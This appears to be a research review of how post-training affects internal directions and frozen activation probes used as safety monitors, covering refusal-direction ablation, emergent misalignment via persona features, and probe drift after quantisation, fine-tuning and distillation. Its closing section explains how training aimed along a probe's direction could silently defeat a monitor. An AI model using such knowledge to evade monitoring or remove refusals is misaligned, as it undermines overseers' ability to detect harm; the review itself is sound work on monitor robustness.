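The base direction did slightly better than the chat model's own direction in five of six tests, and slightly better than the Tülu model's own in all six. Results for Mistral-7B were similar. The comparison is with each model's own direction rather than a random one, but general disruption is unlikely to explain the results because it wouldn't reliably push false statements towards TRUE and true statements towards FALSE.

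The two models therefore seem to use nearly the same direction for this task, and the direction also transfers as a frozen probe. However, the test uses short, unambiguous statements and measures whether a model recognises a fact. Honesty with a user is a different concept, and post-training could affect it more.

Du, Li and colleagues also took whole activations from one model's run on a true statement and patched them into another model's run on a matching false one. Activations from the base model almost always shifted the post-trained model's answer towards TRUE, as expected, but activations from post-trained models often failed to do the same in the base model. Du, Li and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones. In the box-tracking experiments by Prakash and colleagues, by contrast, the base model could use activations from fine-tuned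 versions.

### Refusal directions

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Base LLMs Refuse Too* that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. The base and chat models both refused about 3% of harmless requests. Many researchers had assumed that models learn to refuse only in fine-tuning, including Arditi and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that a single direction can control refusal in chat models.

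They then applied the chat models' refusal directions to the base models. The base models refused more than 88% of harmful requests with either the base or the chat direction added. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen1.5 0.5B, removing the chat direction prevented most of the base model's refusals, so chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism the base model already had.

LLaMA 1 7B was different. Adding a direction still caused refusals, but the base direction often made the model say it didn't understand the request or couldn't do the task. Removing a direction hardly changed how often the base model refused. In Vicuna 7B, its chat version, removing the chat direction suppressed refusals, but removing the base direction didn't.

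The difference may come from the pretraining data. LLaMA 1's data mostly predates ChatGPT, while the newer models may have seen many chatbot answers in pretraining. In the discussion of *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, commenters noted that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction data, as Qwen1.5's may have. Pythia 12B, whose training data is public, refused only 13% of harmful requests, but 100% when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, so a base model's refusal rate depends heavily on the prompt.

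#### From base to chat

For a frozen readout, the more relevant test is whether a direction from the base model works in the chat model. Du, Li and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and the same two post-trained versions. They removed the direction on harmful requests, which should make refusals less common, and added it on harmless ones, which should make them more common. The table gives the share of responses that began with a refusal phrase.

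| Model being steered | Direction from | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No steering | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| Tülu | No steering | 99% | 1% |
| Tülu | Tülu | 79% | 100% |
| Tülu | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Chat | No steering | 98% | 0% |
| Chat | Chat | 1% | 100% |
| Chat | Tülu | 36% | 98% |
| Chat | Base | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect in the chat model. In the Tülu model, it caused refusals of harmless requests but couldn't prevent refusals of harmful ones. It had very low cosine similarity to the refusal directions of both post-trained models. Du, Li and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, and report the same for Qwen1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. This is compatible with the earlier success in those two models, where the chat model's direction worked in the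 base model.

The base direction may not have been a good refusal direction. Removing it from the base model lowered refusals only from 21% to 17%. Since the base model seldom refused, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests probably reflects the topic more than a decision to refuse. The failed transfer could therefore mean that the refusal direction changed, or that the base model had no strong refusal direction.

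The Tülu results favour the second explanation. Tülu and Meta's chat model are separate post-trained versions of the same base model, yet Tülu's refusal direction lowered the chat model's refusals from 98% to 36%. Two sets of post-training data seem to have produced similar refusal directions, which the base model either lacked or used very little.

A model may also have more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes four distinct ones, each producing a different style of refusal. If Llama has several, its base and chat directions could be two different kinds of refusal instead of one feature that rotated. The odd refusals from LLaMA 1 are consistent with this. The practical result for a monitor is similar, because a readout fitted to one kind of refusal could miss another.

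### Reasoning directions

Reasoning models often backtrack, meaning that they drop one line of reasoning and try another, usually after writing "Wait" or "Hmm". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of this habit in a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B:

1. The reasoning model answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked.
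2. They ran both the base model and the reasoning model on these answers and recorded the activations at layer 10.
3. For each model, they averaged the activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack and subtracted the model's overall average.

The base model and the reasoning model each yielded one direction, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (an angle of roughly 42 degrees). Steering the reasoning model with the base model's direction made it write "wait" and "hmm" about as often as steering it with its own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

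The direction had a much larger effect than random noise or directions for other reasoning steps. But noise alone also made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, so without that control the experiment would have overstated the direction's effect. The base model's direction doesn't directly raise the probability of words like "wait", which suggests it represents something more abstract.

Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already had this representation and that fine-tuning connected it to a new behaviour. After fine-tuning, later layers use a feature from pretraining differently.

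The direction would be a poor monitor for backtracking because it was active on many tokens throughout the reasoning model's answers, and its strength didn't reliably indicate when the model would backtrack. Ward and colleagues suspect the direction is one of several signals that act together. They studied a single reasoning model and call the result an existence proof.

Steering can also make a base model reason better. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, steered base models with directions for different reasoning steps. Across several pairs of models and two sets of mathematics problems, this recovered up to 91% of the performance gap between the base model and the reasoning model, while steering only 12% of tokens. They argue that reasoning training mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. These results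 are good evidence that a base model has much of the necessary ability, but weaker evidence that reasoning training left the corresponding directions unchanged.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Narrow fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's behaviour far outside the training topic. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the base model learned to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that training on bad answers strengthens the malicious characters.

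Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for these characters in GPT-4o's activations. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, and applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Run both versions on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and rank the latents by how much their average activation increased.
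2. Add the direction of each of the top 1,000 latents to the original model, and keep those that cause the most misaligned answers.
3. Subtract those directions in the misaligned models and check that the bad behaviour decreases. In both cases, use a strength that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. Read the texts on which the remaining latents fire most strongly.

Ten latents remained. The most effective fired on speech by morally questionable characters, and the team named it the toxic persona latent. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the others fired on sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

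The toxic persona latent, kept fixed, also distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison by how much its activation increased. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the latent was already more active, although the models scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. However, Wang and colleagues had chosen the latent because it responded to this kind of training. They also warn that an ordinary SAE might work less well after longer fine-tuning.

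*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) includes a stricter control. The study repeated the analysis in four open-weight models, steering each with about 30 latents chosen because their descriptions suggested jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or similar traits. In three of the models, it compared these with 50 latents drawn at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most. The table gives the highest misalignment rate each latent reached, averaged across latents, counting only steering strengths at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

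| Model | Selected latents | Random latents from the same pool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The averages are low because only about a fifth of the selected latents, including those in Gemma 3 27B, caused misalignment. The strongest latent, in Gemma 3 27B, raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning.

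Vetter and colleagues also found that how much a latent changed in fine-tuning didn't predict how strongly it could steer the model. Most of the latents that changed a lot concerned things like conversation structure. A list of the features that changed most is therefore a poor guide to which changes matter for behaviour.

#### Finding the subspace first

Both of these studies chose latents by looking at models that were already misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) instead extracted a set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning that would misalign it. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected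 how the prompt had described the speaker.

Nadaf did this for four domains, including code and sports, and found that the resulting subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, which makes this result less remarkable. The interventions are better evidence. Fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of answers to a wide range of questions misaligned. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%, compared with 27.5% for a random subspace of the same size. Adding the persona subspace to the original model raised the rate to 45.4%, while adding a random direction of the same length had no effect.

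Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Its score for giving the trained kind of bad advice fell from 0.902 to zero. A model that never learned to give bad advice in one domain would be expected to behave normally in others, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect on the narrow task from the effect on behavior in other domains. The random subspace also matched the persona subspace in size but not in how heavily the model used it.

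Part of the subspace might represent the model's usual role as an assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, identified a direction that tracks how strongly a model expresses its default assistant persona. Nadaf's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.565 to a direction of this kind. After Nadaf took out the overlap and repeated the removal experiment, the misalignment rate was still 0.0%.

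Other tests suggest that misalignment doesn't depend only on these directions once it has formed. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. In a separate experiment, preventing the trained weight matrices from changing along the subspace made almost no difference to the misalignment rate (26.6% and 26.7%), possibly because these matrices already wrote to the subspace, so training could increase its activity by changing their inputs. DPO reduced toxicity in GPT-2 in a similarly indirect way, leaving the toxic value vectors almost unchanged.

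It is still unclear whether these persona directions come from pretraining. Wang and colleagues, Vetter and colleagues, and Nadaf all started from chat models, so some of the structure could have formed in earlier post-training. Wang and colleagues have some evidence that the directions originate in pretraining, since their latents fire on recognisable characters in ordinary text. A more direct test would be to extract the directions from a base model and use them to steer its chat version.

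### Persona-model collapse

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning not only strengthens a malicious character but also damages the representations a model uses to tell characters apart and play them consistently. They argue that the model therefore can't play all the other characters as well as before, as it should if fine-tuning only strengthened the malicious one.

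Four chat models each played 100 different people and answered 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, with each question repeated ten times. Each model did this before fine-tuning, after training on insecure code, and after training on secure code. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o's share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%. A measure of how consistently the same character answered a repeated question also fell by 75% across the four models.

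Much of this also happened with harmless data. After training on secure code, GPT-4o gave extreme answers 48% of the time, and stability across the four models fell by 60%. The harmful data made both effects worse in every model, but ordinary narrow fine-tuning seems to cause much of the inconsistency. A general loss of ability is a less likely explanation, since no model had a statistically detectable drop on a general knowledge test.

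Costa and Vicente then looked for a matching change inside Qwen3-235B. They gave it descriptions of 1,000 characters and measured how many directions the activations varied along, using the participation ratio:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one of the perpendicular directions that best describe the data. If ten directions have equal variance, PR is 10. If one has half the variance and the other nine share the rest equally, PR is 3.6. Adding the same vector to every character's activation leaves PR unchanged, so a uniform shift towards a malicious character can't lower it.

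At the last layer, PR fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than the change after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two kinds of training differed by only about half a percentage point, and each condition had only one training run. The internal evidence for collapse is therefore much weaker than the behavioural evidence. Costa and Vicente also didn't use steering to test whether the lower PR caused the change in behaviour.

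Another of their comparisons better supports the view that strengthening a malicious character can't be the whole explanation. When they asked the original models to play toxic characters, the models gave low ratings to questions about care and fairness. Most of the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, gave high ratings to nearly everything, including those questions. The toxic characters they tried, at least, don't reproduce that pattern.

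Both changes could happen together. The success of steering suggests that much of the misaligned behaviour depends on a few persona directions. Wang and colleagues reversed nearly all of that behaviour with just 35 steps of training on good data. Neither result shows whether the model regained its ability to play different characters, because the tests only measured misaligned answers.

The two explanations have different consequences for a frozen readout of a malicious persona. If fine-tuning only makes the persona more active, the readout should correctly detect it more often. If fine-tuning makes different characters' activations more alike, the readout may confuse them, and refitting it may not fully restore its accuracy. In Qwen3-235B, the clearest sign of this was near the output, where Du, Tang and colleagues also found the largest changes in their reinforcement-learning run.

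## Frozen probes after ordinary model updates

Developers can fit a probe once and keep using it as a safety monitor while they compress the model to make it cheaper to run, fine-tune it for particular uses or replace it with a newer release. Several studies from 2026 test frozen probes after updates like these that did not use the probe's score in training. The model usually still encodes the concept in a form that a linear probe can detect, and the frozen probe often still ranks inputs well, but its threshold is less reliable.

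### The monitor-staleness benchmark

Duan, in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted linear probes to two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and tested the same probes after 12 kinds of update. There were four monitors:

- The harmfulness monitor separates harmful requests from harmless ones.
- The privacy monitor detects personal information in a text.
- The high-stakes monitor separates high-stakes from low-stakes situations, using artificial examples built from templates.
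- The refusal monitor uses XSTest, a set of prompts that pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that only sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

Each monitor had up to 1,000 examples. The probes read the last token of the prompt at six layers, and Duan fitted five probes per layer on different subsamples of the training data. There were 2,520 tests in all, each of one probe on one updated model.

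Five of the updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. Three were LoRA fine-tunes, one on general instructions, one on safety data and one on rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more were the same LoRA updates merged into the weights. The last, QLoRA, trained a safety LoRA on a model quantised to 4 bits.

| Update | Tests | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
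|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on type | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Unlike fine-tuning, quantisation is designed to leave a model's outputs unchanged, and it apparently leaves most of the activations that probes use unchanged too. QLoRA degraded the probes most, but its result covers only safety training, while the LoRA results are averages over three datasets, so the difference may come partly from the data.

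The number of tests overstates the independent evidence. Merging a LoRA update changes the model only through rounding, so the two LoRA rows repeat nearly the same experiment. Almost exactly the same tests failed in both. Without the merged copies, the fine-tuning results come from four training runs per model. When Duan trained the safety LoRA with three random seeds, the median change in AUC varied by at most 0.024, so a single unusual run probably doesn't explain the result.

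LoRA degraded probes at most depths, and QLoRA did the most damage in the middle layers. A middle layer is therefore not always a safer place for a probe, even though the reinforcement-learning run that Du, Tang and colleagues studied changed the last layers most.

In 42 tests, Duan refitted the probe on the updated model and recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC, so most of the information had survived. Over 12 tests, probes that read the model's response lost more AUC than those that read the prompt (0.082 compared with 0.030).

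The monitors differed widely:

| Monitor | Median AUC before the update | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% |

A third of the tests behind each row involved quantisation, which rarely did harm. Under fine-tuning alone, more than 80% of the privacy tests showed a drop of at least 0.05.

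The refusal monitor's labels give the type of prompt, not whether the model refused it. Its stability is therefore evidence about the model's recognition of unsafe requests. A probe for the model's decision to refuse could behave differently.

AUC also understates some of the losses. With the threshold adjusted to give 1% false alarms, the share of high-stakes examples that the probe caught fell by a median of 12 percentage points, although the median AUC fell by only 0.014.

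Duan used measurements made before testing the updated model, such as the probe's original accuracy and how far apart the two classes were, to partly predict which probes would degrade. For families of updates that were not in the predictor's training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup table of past averages. It had little advantage on a model that was not in its training data, which is unsurprising with only two models.

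### Rotation and shift in a worked example

A simple model compares the effect of a rotation with that of a uniform shift in scores. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful prompts follow bell curves with the same spread, and the two averages are *d* standard deviations apart. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, uses the standard result

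AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Suppose also that the noise is equally large in every direction, and that the probe's *w* points along the line between the two class averages. If an update rotates that line by an angle θ, the frozen probe's separation falls from *d* to *d* cos θ.

In this example, the classes start 4 standard deviations apart and the threshold flags 1% of harmless prompts, which puts it 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average. For the table, we assume that rotation does not change that average.

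| Change | Separation | AUC | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 0.998 | 1% | 95% |
| Rotation by 35 degrees | 3.3 | 0.990 | 1% | 83% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 4.0 | 0.998 | 9% | 99.6% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 4.0 | 0.998 | 0.04% | 75% |

The rotation lowers AUC by only 0.008 but makes the probe miss more than three times as many harmful prompts. The shifts change the false-alarm rate by a factor of 9 in one direction and a factor of more than 20 in the other.

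A rotation lowers AUC more if the probe started out less accurate. With the median starting AUCs in Duan's benchmark, a 35-degree rotation would lower AUC by about 0.048 for the privacy probe, 0.040 for harmfulness, 0.024 for high-stakes and 0.015 for refusal. The real probes degraded in the same order, so some of the apparent difference between concepts may reflect how accurate each probe was at the start. Starting accuracy can't explain the full difference, because the privacy probe's median loss was 17 times the refusal probe's, compared with about 3 times in this example.

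### Rotation with little loss of accuracy

Tsatsos tested probes across much larger updates than LoRA. He fitted a probe to each of four base models and applied it unchanged to a chat model and a reasoning model trained from that base. DeepSeek made the reasoning models by distillation, which here means supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples curated with its larger model, R1. The probes separated safe from unsafe XSTest prompts, and he always tested them on prompt types left out of their training data.

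He also measured how far the safety direction had rotated. This is the average activation on unsafe prompts minus the average on safe ones.

| Base model | AUC in base model | Rotation, distilled | Change in AUC, distilled | Rotation, chat | Change in AUC, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
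| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The simple model predicts a fall of nearly 0.05 for the distilled Llama model, but the actual fall was 0.011. One reason is that the later models separate the two classes better. A probe refitted to the distilled Llama model reached 0.930, while the original probe reached 0.908 in the base model.

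The frozen probes also kept more of the available separation than expected from the angles. In the distilled models, they kept 88% to 98% of what a refitted probe achieved, while the cosines of the angles were between 0.82 and 0.86. Part of the rotation may be into directions that don't affect *w*'s output, which increases the angle without lowering the score. Tsatsos calls this finding exploratory, and it didn't hold consistently in the chat models.

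Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How". Distillation rotated these directions about as much as it rotated the safety direction.

The results also held on OR-Bench, a separate collection of prompts, where the frozen probes' AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. But the probes were much less accurate there, with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.84 in the base models, and a classifier given only the text reached 0.64. The probes may partly detect alarming wording, which is probably easier for a model to keep encoding than a judgement about harm.

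These results mostly agree with Duan's when the comparison uses the same prompts. Duan's refusal probe was also fitted to XSTest, and its median AUC loss was only 0.005. The large losses in the benchmark, which seem to conflict with these results because LoRA is a lighter intervention than distillation, came mostly from other monitors.

In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tested the probe on models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the base model's, and the probe's AUC changed by no more than 0.002. This fits the evidence that short reinforcement-learning runs change features little, but because these models barely changed, we can't tell from them whether a probe would still work after larger changes.

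### Thresholds that move while AUC holds

Shire and Kim measured how false alarms changed when the threshold stayed fixed. In their first group of nine comparisons, most of them between a base model and its chat version, false alarms at least doubled in eight, including the one where they rose from about 1% to 15%. In a second group of nine, mostly between successive chat models or stages of post-training, false alarms at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one.

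These groups also differed in prompt format. The first used raw text for every model, while the second used each chat model's own format. The kind of update may therefore not explain the first group's higher failure rate.

After an update, a fixed threshold can flag too many prompts or too few. When false alarms rose to 15% in Mistral-7B, the share of harmful prompts caught also rose, from 40% to 79%. After the update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2, false alarms fell by about 95%, but the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 74% to 37%, even though AUC only went from 0.978 to 0.973.

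Shire and Kim also followed OLMo-2-7B through post-training, resetting the probe and threshold before each step. The false-alarm rate rose almost sixfold after supervised fine-tuning, then by only 5% after DPO and 6% after reinforcement learning. In Tülu 3, it fell by 22% after DPO and by 9% in the final stage. Supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect, as in the earlier tests on OLMo checkpoints. But the switch from raw text to a chat template happened at the same stage and may have caused part of the increase.

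Most of the change in false alarms comes from the scores of harmless prompts sliding and stretching. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the average and standard deviation of those scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the values afterwards. Shire and Kim replaced each old score *x* with

*x*′ = μ₁ + (*x* − μ₀)σ₁/σ₀

and counted how many of the new scores exceeded the threshold. This gave the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 tests, compared with 73% when they adjusted only the average. The test was easier than it sounds, because the rate had hardly moved in most of the 63. In the 22 where it had moved, the full adjustment succeeded in 77% and the average alone in 41%.

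A developer can fix the false-alarm rate without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold. In the first group of comparisons, this brought the average rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The new threshold doesn't restore the probe's old detection rate. For the Mistral chat model, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update.

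Noticing the problem is harder. Shire and Kim built a check from Duan's AUC criteria and applied it to 156 tests across the layers of the first group. It caught only 1.9% of the cases in which false alarms had doubled or halved. A check based on the average and spread of scores on harmless inputs caught 91.8% of those cases and correctly cleared 89.8% of the rest.

The probes that Tsatsos transferred had a similar problem. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled models. Nobody had set that threshold for a particular false-alarm rate, so it was a poor choice even before the update.

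### Changes in the model and changes in the probe

A refitted probe can give different scores from a frozen one, even on the same activations, because its *w* or *b* differs. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, separated this effect from the effect of changed activations. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B-Instruct, a chat model, to play characters such as Charles Darwin, using 300 in-character answers for each. They fitted one truth probe to the original model and another to each fine-tuned model, and used both probes to score 14,400 statements in both models. The table gives the average scores over 30 characters.

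| | Original probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.89 | −1.32 |
| Fine-tuned model | −1.24 | −1.61 |

Fine-tuning lowered the average score by 0.35 on the original probe and by 0.29 on the refitted one. The two probes therefore give similar estimates of how much the model changed, even though refitting lowers every score by about 0.4. Their directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.97, and their scores for Darwin's statements in the fine-tuned model had a rank correlation of 0.99.

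Other training rotated the truth direction much further. In three models fine-tuned on bad medical advice until they showed emergent misalignment, the original and refitted probes had cosine similarities of 0.35 to 0.58, or angles of roughly 55 to 70 degrees. Sturgeon and colleagues contrast this with the 0.97 for role-play training, but the 0.97 was measured at layer 30 of Llama and the 0.58 at layer 56. At layer 56, role-play training gave an average of 0.82. A more thorough method of character training, which combines DPO with supervised fine-tuning, gave 0.40. These angles may overstate the rotation, because two separately fitted probes can differ even when the underlying feature hasn't moved.

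The more thorough character training also shows how calibration can make a frozen probe seem to fail. Sturgeon and colleagues compared false statements that the character would have believed with false ones it would have rejected. They set the scale so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. At layer 56 of Llama, training had moved the believed statements 0.20 further towards "true" than the rejected ones when measured with the refitted probe, but only 0.04 further when measured with the frozen probe. When they kept the frozen probe's *w* but reset the scale using the trained model's scores, the difference was 0.39, so the old direction still picked up the change that the old scale had made look small.

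The frozen probe sometimes finds the larger effect. In the misaligned version of Llama, statements denying historical atrocities moved towards "true" by 0.48 according to the frozen probe and 0.29 according to the refitted one. In Qwen 3 8B the figures were 0.52 and 0.16. A study that uses only one kind of probe could therefore be wrong about the size of a change by a factor of three or more.

### Realignment without labels

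Refitting needs labelled examples, but a developer who still has the old model can often repair a probe without them:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, and save each pair of activations, *h*_old and *h*_new.
2. Fit a matrix *A* that maps the new activations back to the old ones, so that *A* *h*_new is close to *h*_old.
3. Apply the frozen probe to *A* *h*_new.

The repaired score is

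*w*·(*A* *h*_new) + *b* = (*A*ᵀ*w*)·*h*_new + *b*

so the procedure amounts to replacing *w* with *A*ᵀ*w*. The pairs of activations supply the information that labels would otherwise provide. One matrix works for every linear probe at that layer.

Duan doesn't specify how to fit *A*. Shire and Kim tried two standard methods. Ridge regression chooses the matrix that minimises

Σ ‖*A* *h*_new − *h*_old‖² + λ‖*A*‖²

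where the sum runs over prompts and the second term keeps the entries of *A* small. The Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections. It takes the singular value decomposition of the sum of *h*_old *h*_newᵀ over all prompts, written *PSQ*ᵀ, and sets *A* = *PQ*ᵀ. It suits an update that has turned the activations without stretching them.

Duan evaluated realignment in a separate set of 216 tests. The probes needed no repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired the probes in all the other 111. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered at least half its lost AUC, which is a lenient criterion, but the typical results were much better. The privacy probes returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random rotations and matrices fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so the benefit came from the correspondence between the two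 models.

Realignment is less reliable at restoring the false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim applied it in 27 cases where AUC had hardly fallen. The false-alarm rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases after ridge regression, and in 13 after the Procrustes method. Ridge regression tends to produce values that vary less than the real activations, which could explain why it did worse, but their tests of this explanation gave mixed results. They also cite an anonymous submission, *Fighting the Drift*, in which a realigned probe sometimes performed worse than a refitted one, or even worse than the unrepaired frozen probe.

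Realignment also has a limit that AUC on fixed labels would not reveal. It estimates the activation the old model would have produced, and therefore the score the probe would have given it. This works for a property of the prompt, such as whether it contains an address, but less well for the model's own state. If fine-tuning has made the model comply with a request it used to refuse, a realigned refusal probe may still score it as a refusal.

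Another approach is to describe activations in a way that depends less on the model's coordinates. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) use anchored probes, which read how an activation relates to a set of reference activations from the same model. Rotating all the activations together would not change their similarities to one another. Bakker and Louizos report that these probes lose less accuracy than standard ones after updates and can even transfer between separately trained models. Transfer can still fail even when the new model encodes the property in a readable form.

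### Training near a concept

Fine-tuning that targets the concept a probe detects may degrade the probe more than other fine-tuning does, but the evidence differs between privacy and safety.

In Duan's benchmark, privacy training damaged privacy probes more than any other monitor, while safety training left refusal probes comparatively stable. But the privacy probes may be fragile under any update. In the repair tests, they lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC under each of the three updates, only one of which was privacy training. Duan suggests that the privacy probe depends on fine details of the text, which fine-tuning may displace more easily than a broad concept such as harm. The harmfulness probe fits the expectation better, since it degraded mainly after safety training and lost only 0.017 AUC after privacy training.

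Bakker and Louizos found larger losses than Duan did on the same XSTest prompts. Shire and Kim report that standard probes in two Qwen2.5 models lost an average of 5.1 to 9.7 points of AUC (on a scale of 100) after LoRA training on 256 or 512 examples of refusal. Training on refusal can therefore reduce probe performance on these prompts, and nobody has explained why Duan's refusal probe was more stable.

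The clearest comparison for thresholds comes from LoRA updates that Shire and Kim trained themselves. They fine-tuned the Mistral-7B base model for the same number of steps on either Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, or PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. After 25 steps, the harmfulness probe's false-alarm rate was typically off target by a factor of about 10 with the safety data and 1.6 with the general data. After 100 steps, the factors were about 4.6 and 1.4. AUC at the layer they had selected for the probe stayed above Duan's cut-offs in every run.

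The direction of the movement helps explain the difference. At that layer, 25 steps of safety training moved the average harmless activation by 51 units, with each coordinate measured in its own standard deviations. The cosine similarity between this movement and the probe's direction was only 0.041, but the movement was large enough to shift the average about 2.1 units towards the harmful side. General training moved the average by 29 units, with a cosine similarity of −0.001, so almost none of the movement affected the score. Safety training may have made the model treat more harmless requests as suspicious, in which case some of the extra alarms would reflect a real change in the model.

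Each dataset was used for only one training run, so the difference could partly come from the particular examples or the random seed. The error was largest after 25 steps with either dataset, so training longer didn't make it worse. To settle the question, researchers would need to test every monitor after every kind of training, with several runs of each, and measure AUC and the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold. They would also need to match the probes' starting accuracy, because the same rotation lowers a weak probe's AUC more than a strong one's.

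## Why a small average change does not protect a single readout

Post-training leaves most features roughly where pretraining put them, and frozen probes usually still rank inputs well after ordinary updates. This does not establish that a readout will survive training that uses its own score as a loss or reward. That conclusion relies partly on what Tsatsos calls the preserved-representation assumption, which is that an updated model represents harmfulness similarly enough for a linear classifier fitted to the base model to keep working. He adds that a model can keep most of a representation without keeping it closely enough for a fixed classifier.

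A particular readout can fail after fine-tuning even though fine-tuning usually changes a model's features little on average. The evidence for small changes averages over many directions, and it comes from training that didn't push activations along the readout's own direction. Training that targets the readout does push them that way. The information will probably survive in some form, so a refitted readout is more likely to work than a frozen one.

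### Random and aimed displacement

If training moves an activation by δ, the score of a frozen linear readout with weight vector *w* changes by *w*·δ. If *w* has length 1, this change is the component of δ along *w*.

A random displacement in 4,096 dimensions has its squared length spread evenly, on average, over 4,096 perpendicular directions, so its typical component along *w* is √(1/4,096), or 1/64, of its length. A drift of 20% of the activation's norm (its length) therefore moves the score by about 0.3% of that norm if the drift is random, and by the full 20% if it points along *w*.

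The probe in the earlier example has two classes 4 standard deviations apart and catches 95% of harmful prompts. Suppose that one standard deviation of its score is 2% of the activation's norm. A typical random drift in the unfavourable direction lowers the detection rate from 95% to about 94%. An aimed drift of the same size lowers every score by 10 standard deviations, and the probe detects nothing. An aimed drift of only 3.3% of the norm is enough to make it miss half the harmful prompts. The old and new activations would still have a cosine similarity above 0.999, so a measure of average change would barely register this drift.

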